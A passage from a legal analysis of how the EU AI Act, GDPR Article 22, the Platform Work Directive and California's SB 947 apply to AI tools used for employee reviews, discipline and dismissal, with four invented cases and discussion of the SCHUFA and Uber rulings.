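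A system also loses the exemption if it profiles the people making the decisions. The Commission describes a system that looks for deviations from a company's usual recruitment decisions and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Without that profiling, it could have qualified for the exemption as a pattern detector. Software that employers use to find managers who rate too harshly or too generously could lose the exemption for the same reason. Reporting that ratings in one department have drifted upward is probably safe, but reporting that a particular manager is biased looks much more like profiling.

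The distinction between detecting patterns and evaluating behavior is narrow. The Act's example of a permitted pattern detector is a system that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading. The Commission does not say how a tool can do this for an identifiable teacher without evaluating the teacher's behavior.

### The four cases under the Act

For the four invented cases, assume that the provider built each tool for personnel use and that the high-risk rules already apply.

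In Case A, the manager asks about company policy and the law without giving facts about anyone. A tool that only answers such questions is probably not on the list, because it does not evaluate workers or make decisions about them. If its purpose brings it within point 4(b), for example because the vendor sells it as a dismissal assistant, it closely resembles the Commission's example of a preparatory tool, which shows an official the relevant provisions. A provider that relies on the filter must document and register the tool, but the employee sees no difference. Neither route protects an employee whose manager acts on a wrong answer about the law.

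Case B, in which AI edits a review that a manager has already written and rated, is almost the same as the Commission's example of the promotion reports. The tool is exempt as long as its purpose is limited to wording. An edit that makes two missed deadlines sound like a habit exceeds the condition, since the Commission excludes changes that affect the person's legal or economic position. One bad edit would not make the tool high-risk, because classification depends on the tool's intended purpose. The case for exempting a tool that proposes a rating, or writes the review from a manager's rough notes, is much weaker because the manager had not finished the work.

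In Case C, the manager uploads an employee's file and the tool recommends dismissal. The tool is high-risk because it evaluates the employee's performance or behavior, makes a case-specific recommendation, and profiles the employee. The Commission describes the evaluation provision as covering systems that evaluate workers "systematically," and a provider might object that one question about one person is not systematic. This objection is weak because the provider sells the tool for repeated use and the Act lists termination separately. The tool would be high-risk even if the manager rejected the recommendation.

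Case D, in which software scores all staff and flags the lowest 5%, is high-risk for the same reasons, even if the manager reviews each file carefully. The quality of that review matters when a regulator assesses the employer's oversight, and matters even more under the European rules that depend on human involvement.

The Act may not cover Case D if the software uses a fixed formula, because the Act applies only to AI systems. In a footnote about websites that match voters with parties, the Commission says that purely rule-based or statistical matching, with no adaptive or inferential features, does not qualify as one. By the same reasoning, software that divides each person's sales by hours worked and lists the bottom 5% would probably fall outside the Act, even though the employees listed are no less at risk of dismissal than if a machine-learning model had selected them.

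### Is the Commission's reading too broad?

A vendor or employer could object that the European Commission reads Annex III too broadly. The annex refers to systems that "make decisions," and a tool that advises a manager does not make one. It also refers to systems that monitor *and* evaluate, yet the Commission treats either as enough. The vendor or employer could add that this reading gives an inexpensive tool that offers a supervisor a second opinion the same compliance duties as software that deactivates workers on its own. As a result, smaller employers may give up useful tools, or managers may turn to general-purpose chatbots, over which the employer has less control.

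The text of the Act supports the Commission on advice. Article 14 requires the designers of high-risk systems to take account of automation bias, particularly in systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons." Article 26 requires employers to notify people about listed systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about them. Neither provision would make much sense if a system stopped being high-risk whenever a person made the decision. Such an exemption would also let any employer avoid the rules by asking someone to click "confirm."

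The reply is weaker on "monitor and evaluate." Recital 57 refers to "monitoring or evaluation," which supports the Commission, but recitals explain a law and cannot override its articles. A court could decide that a system must both monitor and evaluate to be covered. This would help the provider of a tool that only collects data, but not the provider of a scoring tool, which normally does both.

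The complaint about cost is fair, but much of it concerns the Act rather than the draft guidelines. Article 6(3) itself excludes systems that profile people from the filter, so softer final guidelines could not change that. The Commission could still help smaller employers by adding examples about file summaries and written warnings, where the draft is unclear.

### What the provider and employer must do

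The Act places duties on both the provider of a high-risk system and the employer that uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text of the Act with the 2026 changes marked. The duties can also apply to companies based outside the EU (Faegre Drinker, 2026). For example, they could apply when an HR team in New York uses AI scores to manage staff in Dublin.

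Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case. For a tool that recommends dismissals, a bare score with a "confirm" button would be hard to defend. But the article only makes it possible for managers to disagree with the score, and does not require them to write down their own view before seeing it. Whether this kind of oversight works has to be judged from the evidence on human review.

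Most of the employer's duties are in Article 26. The employer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose
- monitor how the system works, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk
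- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise

The duty on input data would apply to a manager who uploads the complaints about an employee but leaves out the good reviews. The duty to keep logs may not last long enough to be much use in a dispute. If software suggests a low rating in January and the employer relies on it for a dismissal in November, the employer may already have deleted the log of that suggestion.

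Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. Article 26 also requires employers to tell individuals when a listed system makes or assists decisions about them. The Act does not give workers a veto over the system's use, but it expressly allows national laws and collective agreements that are more favorable to workers.

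Article 86 gives workers a right to an explanation after an employer makes a decision on the basis of a listed high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the worker in a similarly significant way, and the worker must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer then has to explain clearly the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right still applies when a manager signs the decision, but an employer may dispute that it was made "on the basis of" the output by claiming that the manager had already decided. Without a record of the manager's earlier view, neither side can easily prove its version.

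The right to an explanation has other limits. A first warning may not have legal effects, though a dismissal plainly does. The right does not cover exempt tools, so an employee in Case B could not use Article 86 to find out how the AI had changed the wording of a review. The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

Article 4 still applies in Cases A and B. It requires employers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the class of the system. The European Union weakened this duty in 2026, so employers no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of understanding.

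### Penalties

A provider or employer that breaches its main duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts in each case, and the European Union extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies in 2026. Authorities can also fine a provider that wrongly classifies a system as exempt to avoid the rules.

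The Act's €15 million maximum fine covers breaches of Article 26 but not Article 86, so the penalty for an ordinary employer that refuses to explain a dismissal depends on each member state's rules. A fine does not compensate the worker. The worker can complain to the authority, but under the Act a breach of these rules does not invalidate a dismissal, so anyone who wants the job back has to rely on employment law.

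### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules for employment do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. According to the European Union's Official Journal, the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents national governments, took its decision on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the Official Journal is the authoritative record.

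One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. If a provider follows them, its system is presumed to comply. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

Many tools will stay outside the rules even after December 2027. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers the type and model of a system, so it includes copies sold later. An employer could therefore buy a scoring tool in 2029 and have none of the high-risk duties, provided that the vendor first sold the same model in 2027 and has not changed its design. Systems intended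 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

How long the exemption lasts for a private employer depends on what counts as a significant change. HR software changes often. Replacing the language model behind a system's recommendations arguably changes its design, while adjusting the dashboard does not. Employers that want to rely on the exemption will need to know what each update does, and they usually have to ask the vendor.

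The amendment did not expressly postpone Article 86, because it delayed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Formally, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define which workplace tools are high-risk do not start until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also refers to the whole Act, and every tool now in use predates December 2027. An employee dismissed today on the advice of an AI tool could ask for an explanation under Article 86, but the employer would have a strong argument for refusing.

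## European rules that depend on human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, so a manager's careful review of the output can determine whether the article applies. Such a review does not change an AI tool's class under the AI Act. Article 22 also covers software without any AI, such as a fixed formula that lists the bottom 5% of sales staff. It has applied since 2018, whereas the AI Act's high-risk rules for employment start in December 2027.

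### The three elements of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling," that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In its SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU, 2023) treated this as a general ban that applies even if the person never invokes it. The court identified three conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply.

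The first requirement is a decision, which the GDPR doesn't define. The court reads the word broadly enough to include a "measure" that significantly affects someone, so cutting off someone's shifts can count as a decision even without a formal letter.

The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. Under guidelines by the EU's data protection regulators, quoted in lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a decision does not meet this condition if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account. In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch regulator added that the reviewer must have real authority to overrule the software and must do so when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. A manager who sees only a score has no other factors to consider, even if they have that authority.

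Finally, the effect must be serious. A dismissal ends a contract, so it has legal effects, and an unpaid suspension costs the worker income. A first written warning less clearly qualifies, but the case for including it is stronger if the employer's policy makes dismissal automatic after a second warning.

An employer may still make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The contract and consent exceptions are hard to use for dismissals. Automation is hard to justify as necessary because employers dismissed people for poor performance long before they had scoring software, and few employees feel free to refuse their employer's request for consent.

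Under either of those two exceptions, the employer must at least let the employee obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five residents in a Dutch survey did not know about the right to human intervention. The exceptions are narrower still for sensitive data such as health or union membership, which matters if an attendance score draws on sick leave.

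### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after the agency gave it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

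The CJEU rejected that argument. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Since the score played a "determining role," producing it was itself an automated decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. Producing the same score might not be a decision if banks regularly lent to people with low scores.

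The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

### Does SCHUFA apply to an employer's own manager?

Part of the court's reasoning also fits a case in which an employer's own software scores its staff and its own manager dismisses those with low scores. If a low score leads to dismissal in almost all cases, it plays as large a role as SCHUFA's score did. If Article 22 did not cover such scores, an employer could try to avoid it by adding a manager's signature.

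The argument about the gap fits less well when an employer both produces the score and makes the decision. The court was dealing with "three stakeholders" (the agency, the bank and the customer), whereas here the employee can ask the employer about both the score and the decision. Courts also have less need to treat the score as a decision, because a manager's signature without any review already fails the ordinary test of human involvement.

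The difference matters most when a careful manager nearly always agrees with the software. If a manager spends an hour on each of 100 files and confirms the software's recommendation to dismiss in 97, all 97 are human decisions under the ordinary test, but a broad reading of SCHUFA would treat the software's scores as the decisions. The employer probably has the better argument, because the court limited its ruling to circumstances like those before it. But the employee's argument is serious, because the court did not ask how carefully bank staff had considered each application.

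An employer that gets scores from another company is closer to the facts of SCHUFA. For example, a staffing agency might rate temporary workers and send the ratings to client firms, which then refuse almost everyone below a certain rating. The case would then be a strong precedent for treating the agency's rating as the decision.

### What Uber's reviewers did

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and did not hear their side before it cut off their work.

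Uber's software detected possible fraud, and a specialized team in Kraków then investigated using internal protocols and its own experience. Two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In 2021 the lower court accepted this as meaningful human intervention. The drivers had not contested Uber's account of the process, and the court concluded that the decisions were not fully automated (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

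The appeal court reached the opposite conclusion because Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act." The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. The rule requiring two people to agree was not evidence of what those two people had done in a particular driver's case.

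The court found only that Uber had failed to prove a meaningful review, which leaves open whether the Kraków team investigated anything. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three drivers were wrongly refused information but that the fourth had not sufficiently shown this. WageIndicator's summary ends by saying that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts its own account of the court's reasoning. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* and Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a lawyer who assisted the drivers, both report that the court found the reviews merely symbolic.

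WageIndicator reports that the Ola drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score," an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. The lower court had already ordered Ola to explain automated fines and deductions. On appeal, the judges treated the fraud scores as automated decisions too, eight months before SCHUFA. They also applied Article 22 to the way the platforms allocated rides. Software that gives a worker fewer or worse jobs can therefore come under Article 22 even if nobody has accused the worker of anything.

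The appeal court largely granted the drivers' requests for information, according to Metikoš (2023), but it did not order Uber to reopen their accounts. The drivers needed further litigation to get the information, and in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, according to the drivers' union, ADCU, in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

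### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for fully automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final decision yet, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

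The fine covers temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Its list does not include permanent blocks for fraud, which is consistent with Uber's statement to Reuters that it never permanently deactivated an account for fraud without human review (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

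The fine is therefore a less useful precedent than the 2023 rulings for employers that use AI advice, despite its size. It concerns decisions with no human reviewer, so it does not establish how much review is enough. It is more useful on discipline. The regulators considered even temporary blocks serious enough for Article 22 because drivers could not earn through Uber while blocked. The same reasoning would cover an employee whom software suspends without pay.

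In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective claim published by Rechtspraak, a drivers' organization argues that Uber's automated fares and ride allocation also breach Article 22. The case could extend the rule to drivers' pay.

### What the employer has to explain

If Article 22 applies, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved." The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

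The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. However complicated the system is, the explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let her see which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

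For an employee with a low performance score, a useful explanation might be that closing ten more customer complaints a month would have raised the score above the cut-off. Such an explanation is harder to give in Case D, where the cut-off for the lowest 5% depends on how everyone else performed, so a full explanation may reveal colleagues' data. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the employee may see.

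If the manager genuinely made the decision, Article 22's rules do not require the employer to give this explanation. The AI Act's separate right to an explanation may apply once the Act's high-risk rules start to apply. The employee can still ask for a copy of their personal data and check whether it is accurate. In principle, this includes data the employer generated about them, such as a score or a chatbot's assessment.

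### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has gone further for people who work through apps. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers digital labor platforms, such as those for food delivery and ride-hailing, and its rules on automated systems protect self-employed workers as well as employees. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of people working through apps in the EU at about 43 million.

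Article 2 of the directive defines automated decision-making systems as those that platforms use "to take or support" decisions that significantly affect workers, including decisions on pay, access to work, and the restriction, suspension or termination of an account. Because the definition omits Article 22's word "solely," it covers a system that only recommends a suspension, even if a manager considers the recommendation for an hour.

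Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally harmful. Unlike the GDPR, the directive has no exception for consent. The platform must also have enough people to oversee its systems, and they must have the training and authority to override the systems' decisions. It may not dismiss or discipline these people for doing that job.

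Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of any significant decision that a system made or supported. If the platform suspends or terminates an account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review and must receive a reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

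The directive does not specify how carefully a person must consider a termination. A platform could argue that having an employee click "confirm" is enough. That reading would defeat the purpose of the rule, and the Amsterdam rulings give courts a reason to demand proof of a real review. The right to written reasons also makes a careless review riskier, because someone at the platform has to explain the decision on the day it takes effect.

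Most governments have not yet put these rules into national law. All but four of the 27 member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had put the rules into law: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half of the others were debating legislation, and France was still drafting its law. The fourth country is probably Lithuania, which is tagged with those three in a Hungarian news report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

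On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged member states to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). A directive generally binds governments, not private companies, so a courier in a country that has not implemented it usually cannot rely on it alone to challenge a platform's decision. Article 22 of the GDPR still protects that courier because the GDPR applies without a national law to implement it.

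### Cases C and D

In Case C, a manager uploads an employee's file to a chatbot and follows its recommendation to dismiss the employee. Article 22 probably does not apply, because the manager chose to look into this employee, selected the documents and could have rejected the advice. SCHUFA does not help the employee much, because a single recommendation does not show that the employer follows the chatbot in almost all cases.

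The answer could change if the company required managers to put every disciplinary case through the chatbot and they almost always followed its recommendation. It could also change if a manager pasted the recommendation into a dismissal letter without reading the file. In either situation, the employer would need evidence of what the manager had considered. Uber's experience suggests that a written policy saying managers make the final decision would not be enough.

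In Case D, software flags the lowest-scoring 5% of staff and a manager confirms each dismissal. If the manager clicks through 100 names in a morning without opening the files, the dismissals are automated decisions, and the employer would struggle to find an exception that allows them. If the manager examines each person's work, hears their explanation and sometimes keeps someone the software flagged, the decisions are probably outside Article 22. If the manager does all this but still confirms nearly every dismissal, the employer is open to the SCHUFA argument.

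Employees whom the software did not flag never face this review, even if some perform worse than those it flagged. Article 22 does little to prevent this if the later human review is genuine.

The Platform Work Directive would cover both cases if the employer were a delivery platform and the workers its couriers. In Case C, the chatbot's recommendation would have supported the decision, so the courier could ask for an explanation. The directive places no such duties on an ordinary employer that uses the same tools to manage office or warehouse staff.

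### Proposals to widen or loosen the rules

The European Parliament wants to remove that difference between platforms and other employers. In December 2025 it asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management that would cover workers generally. Under its recommendations, a person would have to make decisions on dismissal and discipline, and workers could ask for an explanation of decisions that software had made or supported. These rules would cover both Case C and Case D, however carefully the manager reviewed the advice.

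The Parliament's request places no duties on employers today. The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, and the Commission may refuse such a request if it gives reasons. That same month, the Commission had begun consulting unions and employers on a planned Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among the topics, and it aimed to present a proposal by the end of 2026. The Parliament and the Council would have to agree to any proposal, and member states would have to put a directive into national law.

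The Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package published in November 2025 and separate from the amendment that delayed the AI Act. The proposal would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organizations may make them. According to PPC Land, it would also let a company automate a decision even if a person could have made it. This would weaken one of the main objections to automating dismissals under the exception for contracts, which is that a manager could make the decision instead. An employer would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract.

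The change was still a proposal in August 2026, when the Dutch regulator fined Uber. PPC Land suggests that the new wording would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. That may be true of the automated blocks, but the regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22 with a more permissive rule.

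## California's law on AI in discipline and dismissal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, on September 30, 2026, and its duties start on July 1, 2027. Whether the act applies depends on how heavily the employer relied on the software's output, so it can still apply after a genuine human review, which would take a dismissal outside Article 22 of the GDPR. No other US state bans employers from relying solely on such software to discipline or dismiss people, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

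Lawmakers cut the bill repeatedly during 2026. Many published accounts describe something stronger than the chaptered text, the version that became law.

### Three levels of reliance

SB 947 applies to an automated decision system (ADS), whose "simplified output," such as a score, classification or recommendation, assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The employer's duties depend on how much it relied on that output for a disciplinary or termination decision:

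- Sole reliance: The law bans it.
- Primary reliance: The employer must have a person corroborate the decision and must give the employee a written notice along with it. If the employee asks, the employer must also provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the ADS used.
- Lesser reliance: None of these duties apply.

If the person cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

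The notice must be a separate document in plain language. It must state that the employer relied primarily on an ADS, that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that the employer may not retaliate. It must also say whom the employee can contact. It does not have to name the software, disclose the score or give reasons for the decision.

Three further bans apply no matter how little the employer relied on the output. An employer may not use an ADS to break employment or civil rights law, to infer protected characteristics such as race or disability, or to "predict and take adverse action against a worker" for exercising legal rights. Tobey and colleagues call the last ban broadly worded, but it is slightly narrower than in the June version of the bill, which read "predict *or* take." Under the final wording, an employer that uses software to predict which employees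 are open to joining a union, but takes no action against them, probably does not break this rule.

The law covers public and private employers of any size. It exempts some aircraft and defense work under federal rules, and a union can waive it in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions.

### When reliance becomes primary

SB 947 does not define "primarily." The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, objected to the omission in a letter to the bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, shortly before the final votes.

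The word could refer to the output's weight among the reasons for a decision, or to its role in causing the decision. Suppose software flags a salesperson, and the manager then spends a week calling customers, discovers falsified orders and dismisses the salesperson for them. The output had little weight among the reasons for the dismissal, but it was a decisive cause because the manager would never have looked without the flag.

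Interpreting "primarily" by the weight given to the score fits the word's ordinary meaning better and rewards employers who investigate. It also makes the law easier to avoid, because an employer can list four other factors in the dismissal letter and describe the score as one of five.

The rule on proof makes that tactic riskier. Once someone has shown that the employer used an ADS to make the decision, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on the ADS or that it complied with the law. A list of factors that HR wrote after the employee complained would be poor evidence, and a dated note of the manager's view from before the output appeared would be much better. An employer that is unsure whether it primarily relied on the ADS can corroborate the decision and send the notice anyway, which takes little work for a single dismissal.

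The rule on proof contains a drafting slip. It applies when an ADS "was used to make a disciplinary or deactivation decision," although the rest of the law refers to disciplinary or termination decisions. "Deactivation" is left over from earlier versions that covered people who work through apps. An employer could argue that the burden does not shift in an ordinary dismissal. This argument is unconvincing if the dismissal was for misconduct or poor work, because such a dismissal is also disciplinary. It is more plausible for a layoff in which software ranked the staff.

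A bigger weakness is that the employee may never find out about the software. The employer judges whether it relied primarily on the software. If it wrongly decides that it did not, it sends no notice, and the employee has no particular reason to complain. The employee's right to a description of the data depends on the same judgment. The Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces the law, can investigate, but needs some reason to look at that employer.

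### What counts as corroboration

The person checking the decision may use the "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output." SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post, objects that this lets people check a system's output using the system's own data.

How serious that is depends on which data the reviewer opens. For example, AI cameras in delivery vans penalized drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who watches the footage will see the other car and should reject the score, but one who opens only the log will find 14 incidents of hard braking, consistent with the score. Both have used data behind the output. Checking the same data the system used can expose a wrong calculation or a bad interpretation, but it cannot reveal that a sensor was faulty or that the system never recorded a relevant fact.

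The employer may instead use "other relevant corroborating or supporting information." This "may include" materials such as supervisors' evaluations and personnel files, but none of these is required.

SB 947 does not require an evaluation to be a person's own work or to be independent of the ADS. AI could therefore draft a review from the same dashboard figures that produced the recommendation to dismiss, and that review would only appear to support the recommendation. The Labor Commissioner could argue that such a review corroborates nothing, but the argument is harder to make because the law expressly allows the original data.

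The law also doesn't require the person who does the check to have training or seniority, or to be uninvolved in the case. The employer must "direct a human" to do it, and that person can be the manager who wants the dismissal. The EU AI Act, by contrast, sets requirements for the people who oversee high-risk systems. California also does not expressly require a record of the check, though an employer without one would struggle to prove that it complied.

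Still, the duty places some limits on employers. The person must corroborate the *decision*, and a correct score does not necessarily justify a dismissal. Predictions should also be hard to corroborate, and an employer must not use output it cannot corroborate. If software forecasts that an employee will miss next quarter's targets, past results may make the forecast plausible, but nobody can yet confirm it.

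### Reviews, formulas and chatbots

The duties on corroboration, notice and data apply only to disciplinary and termination decisions. A performance review is neither, even if AI proposed the rating and the employee loses a bonus because of it. The employee may be unable to challenge the AI's part in the review unless the employer uses the review in a dismissal months later and relies primarily on an automated decision system (ADS) for that dismissal.

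The law does not define "disciplinary." A written warning almost certainly qualifies. It is less clear whether a performance improvement plan does, because employers often describe these plans as support but treat failure as grounds for dismissal.

An ADS need not use AI, because the definition also includes "data analytics." That is broad enough to cover a fixed formula that ranks sales staff and flags the bottom 5%. Such a formula would probably fall outside the EU AI Act. The law excludes calculators and databases, but software that sorts people into those to keep and those to consider dismissing does more than either. The law also excludes "identity and access management tools," which control passes and logins. That exclusion might cover much of the software that locked the developer Ibrahim Diallo out of his office, a case the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection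 Committee described at length in its analysis of the bill.

The law covers chatbots less clearly, because its definition of an ADS requires "simplified output" and chatbots answer in free text. The definition includes AI without excluding generative AI, and it lists recommendations, so a chatbot's answer of "I would dismiss" should be covered even when paragraphs of explanation surround it. A page of considerations on both sides, with no conclusion, is much less clearly simplified output. An employer disputing coverage could cite the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which described ADS as typically predictive AI that produces scores, classifications or recommendations, and contrasted it with generative AI such as ChatGPT, which produces detailed text. But the word "typically" leaves room for other systems.

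### The four cases under SB 947

In Case A, a manager asks a chatbot about company policy and the law without giving facts about anyone. SB 947 probably does not apply, even if the answer is wrong and the manager acts on it, because the answer is general information and not a score, classification or recommendation about a person.

In Case B, AI edits the wording of a review that a manager has already written and rated. Nobody is making a disciplinary or termination decision, so the duties do not arise. If the employer later uses the review to corroborate a recommendation to dismiss, it does not have to tell the employee that AI changed the wording.

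In Case C, a manager uploads an employee's file to a chatbot and follows its recommendation to dismiss. The employer's duties depend on what the manager thought beforehand. If the manager was undecided or leaning toward a warning, the employer probably relied primarily on the output, assuming the chatbot counts as an ADS. The employer then owes the employee a notice and needs corroboration, but the uploaded file is itself data used to produce the output. A manager who rereads the file and still agrees has arguably done enough. If the manager left good reviews out of the file, however, rereading it may overlook them too.

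If the manager had already decided to dismiss and wanted reassurance, they probably did not rely primarily on the AI's advice. The employer would have to prove this, which would be harder if the chat log opened with "should I warn or dismiss?"

In Case D, software flags the lowest-scoring 5% of staff and a manager confirms each dismissal. A manager who clicks through 100 names without opening a file has relied solely on the software, which the law bans. If the manager opens each file but mainly checks that the score is right, the employer has relied primarily on the output and must send 100 notices. The manager must also corroborate the decision to dismiss. Confirming that someone ranks in the bottom 5% does not show that their work is bad enough to justify dismissal, because somebody always ranks there.

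If primary reliance depends on how much weight the manager gave the software's output, a manager who investigates each person and finds separate grounds for dismissal may not have relied primarily on the software. If it depends on causation, the employer would still owe the notices, because the software's output determined which employees the manager considered dismissing.

### Enforcement

An employee cannot sue directly under SB 947, according to McNerney's office. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors may enforce the law. The penalty is $500 per violation. If each of the 100 careless dismissals in Case D counts as one violation, the total is $50,000. The law does not specify whether a dismissal that lacks both corroboration and a notice counts as one violation or two.

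In court, the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor can seek an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees on top of the penalty. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) also lists reinstatement as a possible remedy, though SB 947 does not mention it. Employees may also be able to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them seek many Labor Code civil penalties on the state's behalf. SB 947 neither mentions that act nor excludes it.

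The law's effect will depend largely on how many cases the Labor Commissioner takes. The final law allows the commissioner to enforce it but doesn't require this, as the June versions of the bill did. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment reported an estimate, based on similar legislation, that administration would probably cost the state at least millions of dollars a year.

### From SB 7 to the final law

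McNerney's first attempt, SB 7, passed in September 2025. HR Dive reported that it would have regulated AI in hiring and promotion as well as discipline and termination. It would also have required employers to notify workers before using an automated decision system. Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that unregulated use could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that applied to "even the most innocuous tools." He also criticized a ban on using customer ratings as the main input, because ratings can help employers reward good work. He further argued, in a passage quoted by the Business Software Alliance, that new state privacy regulations would partly cover automated discipline and dismissal, so California should "assess the efficacy of these regulations" first.

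SB 947 dropped the requirement to give notice before use. Early versions restored the ban on relying mainly on customer ratings, but it was removed by mid-June. Newsom's wish to see the privacy regulations in operation went largely unmet, because businesses don't have to comply with the regulations' rules on automated decisions until January 1, 2027, only six months before SB 947 takes effect.

The committees' analyses and the chaptered text show how much else lawmakers removed:

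| | March 26, 2026 | June 16, 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the human check | Any use "to assist" the decision | Primary reliance | Primary reliance |
| The check itself | Independent investigation | Independent investigation | Corroboration, which may use the same data |
| People covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Predicting behavior | Banned | Banned if intended for an employment decision | No general ban |
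| What the worker can request | Copy of 12 months of data | Copy of 12 months of data | Description of the data |
| Worker's own right to sue | Yes | No | No |

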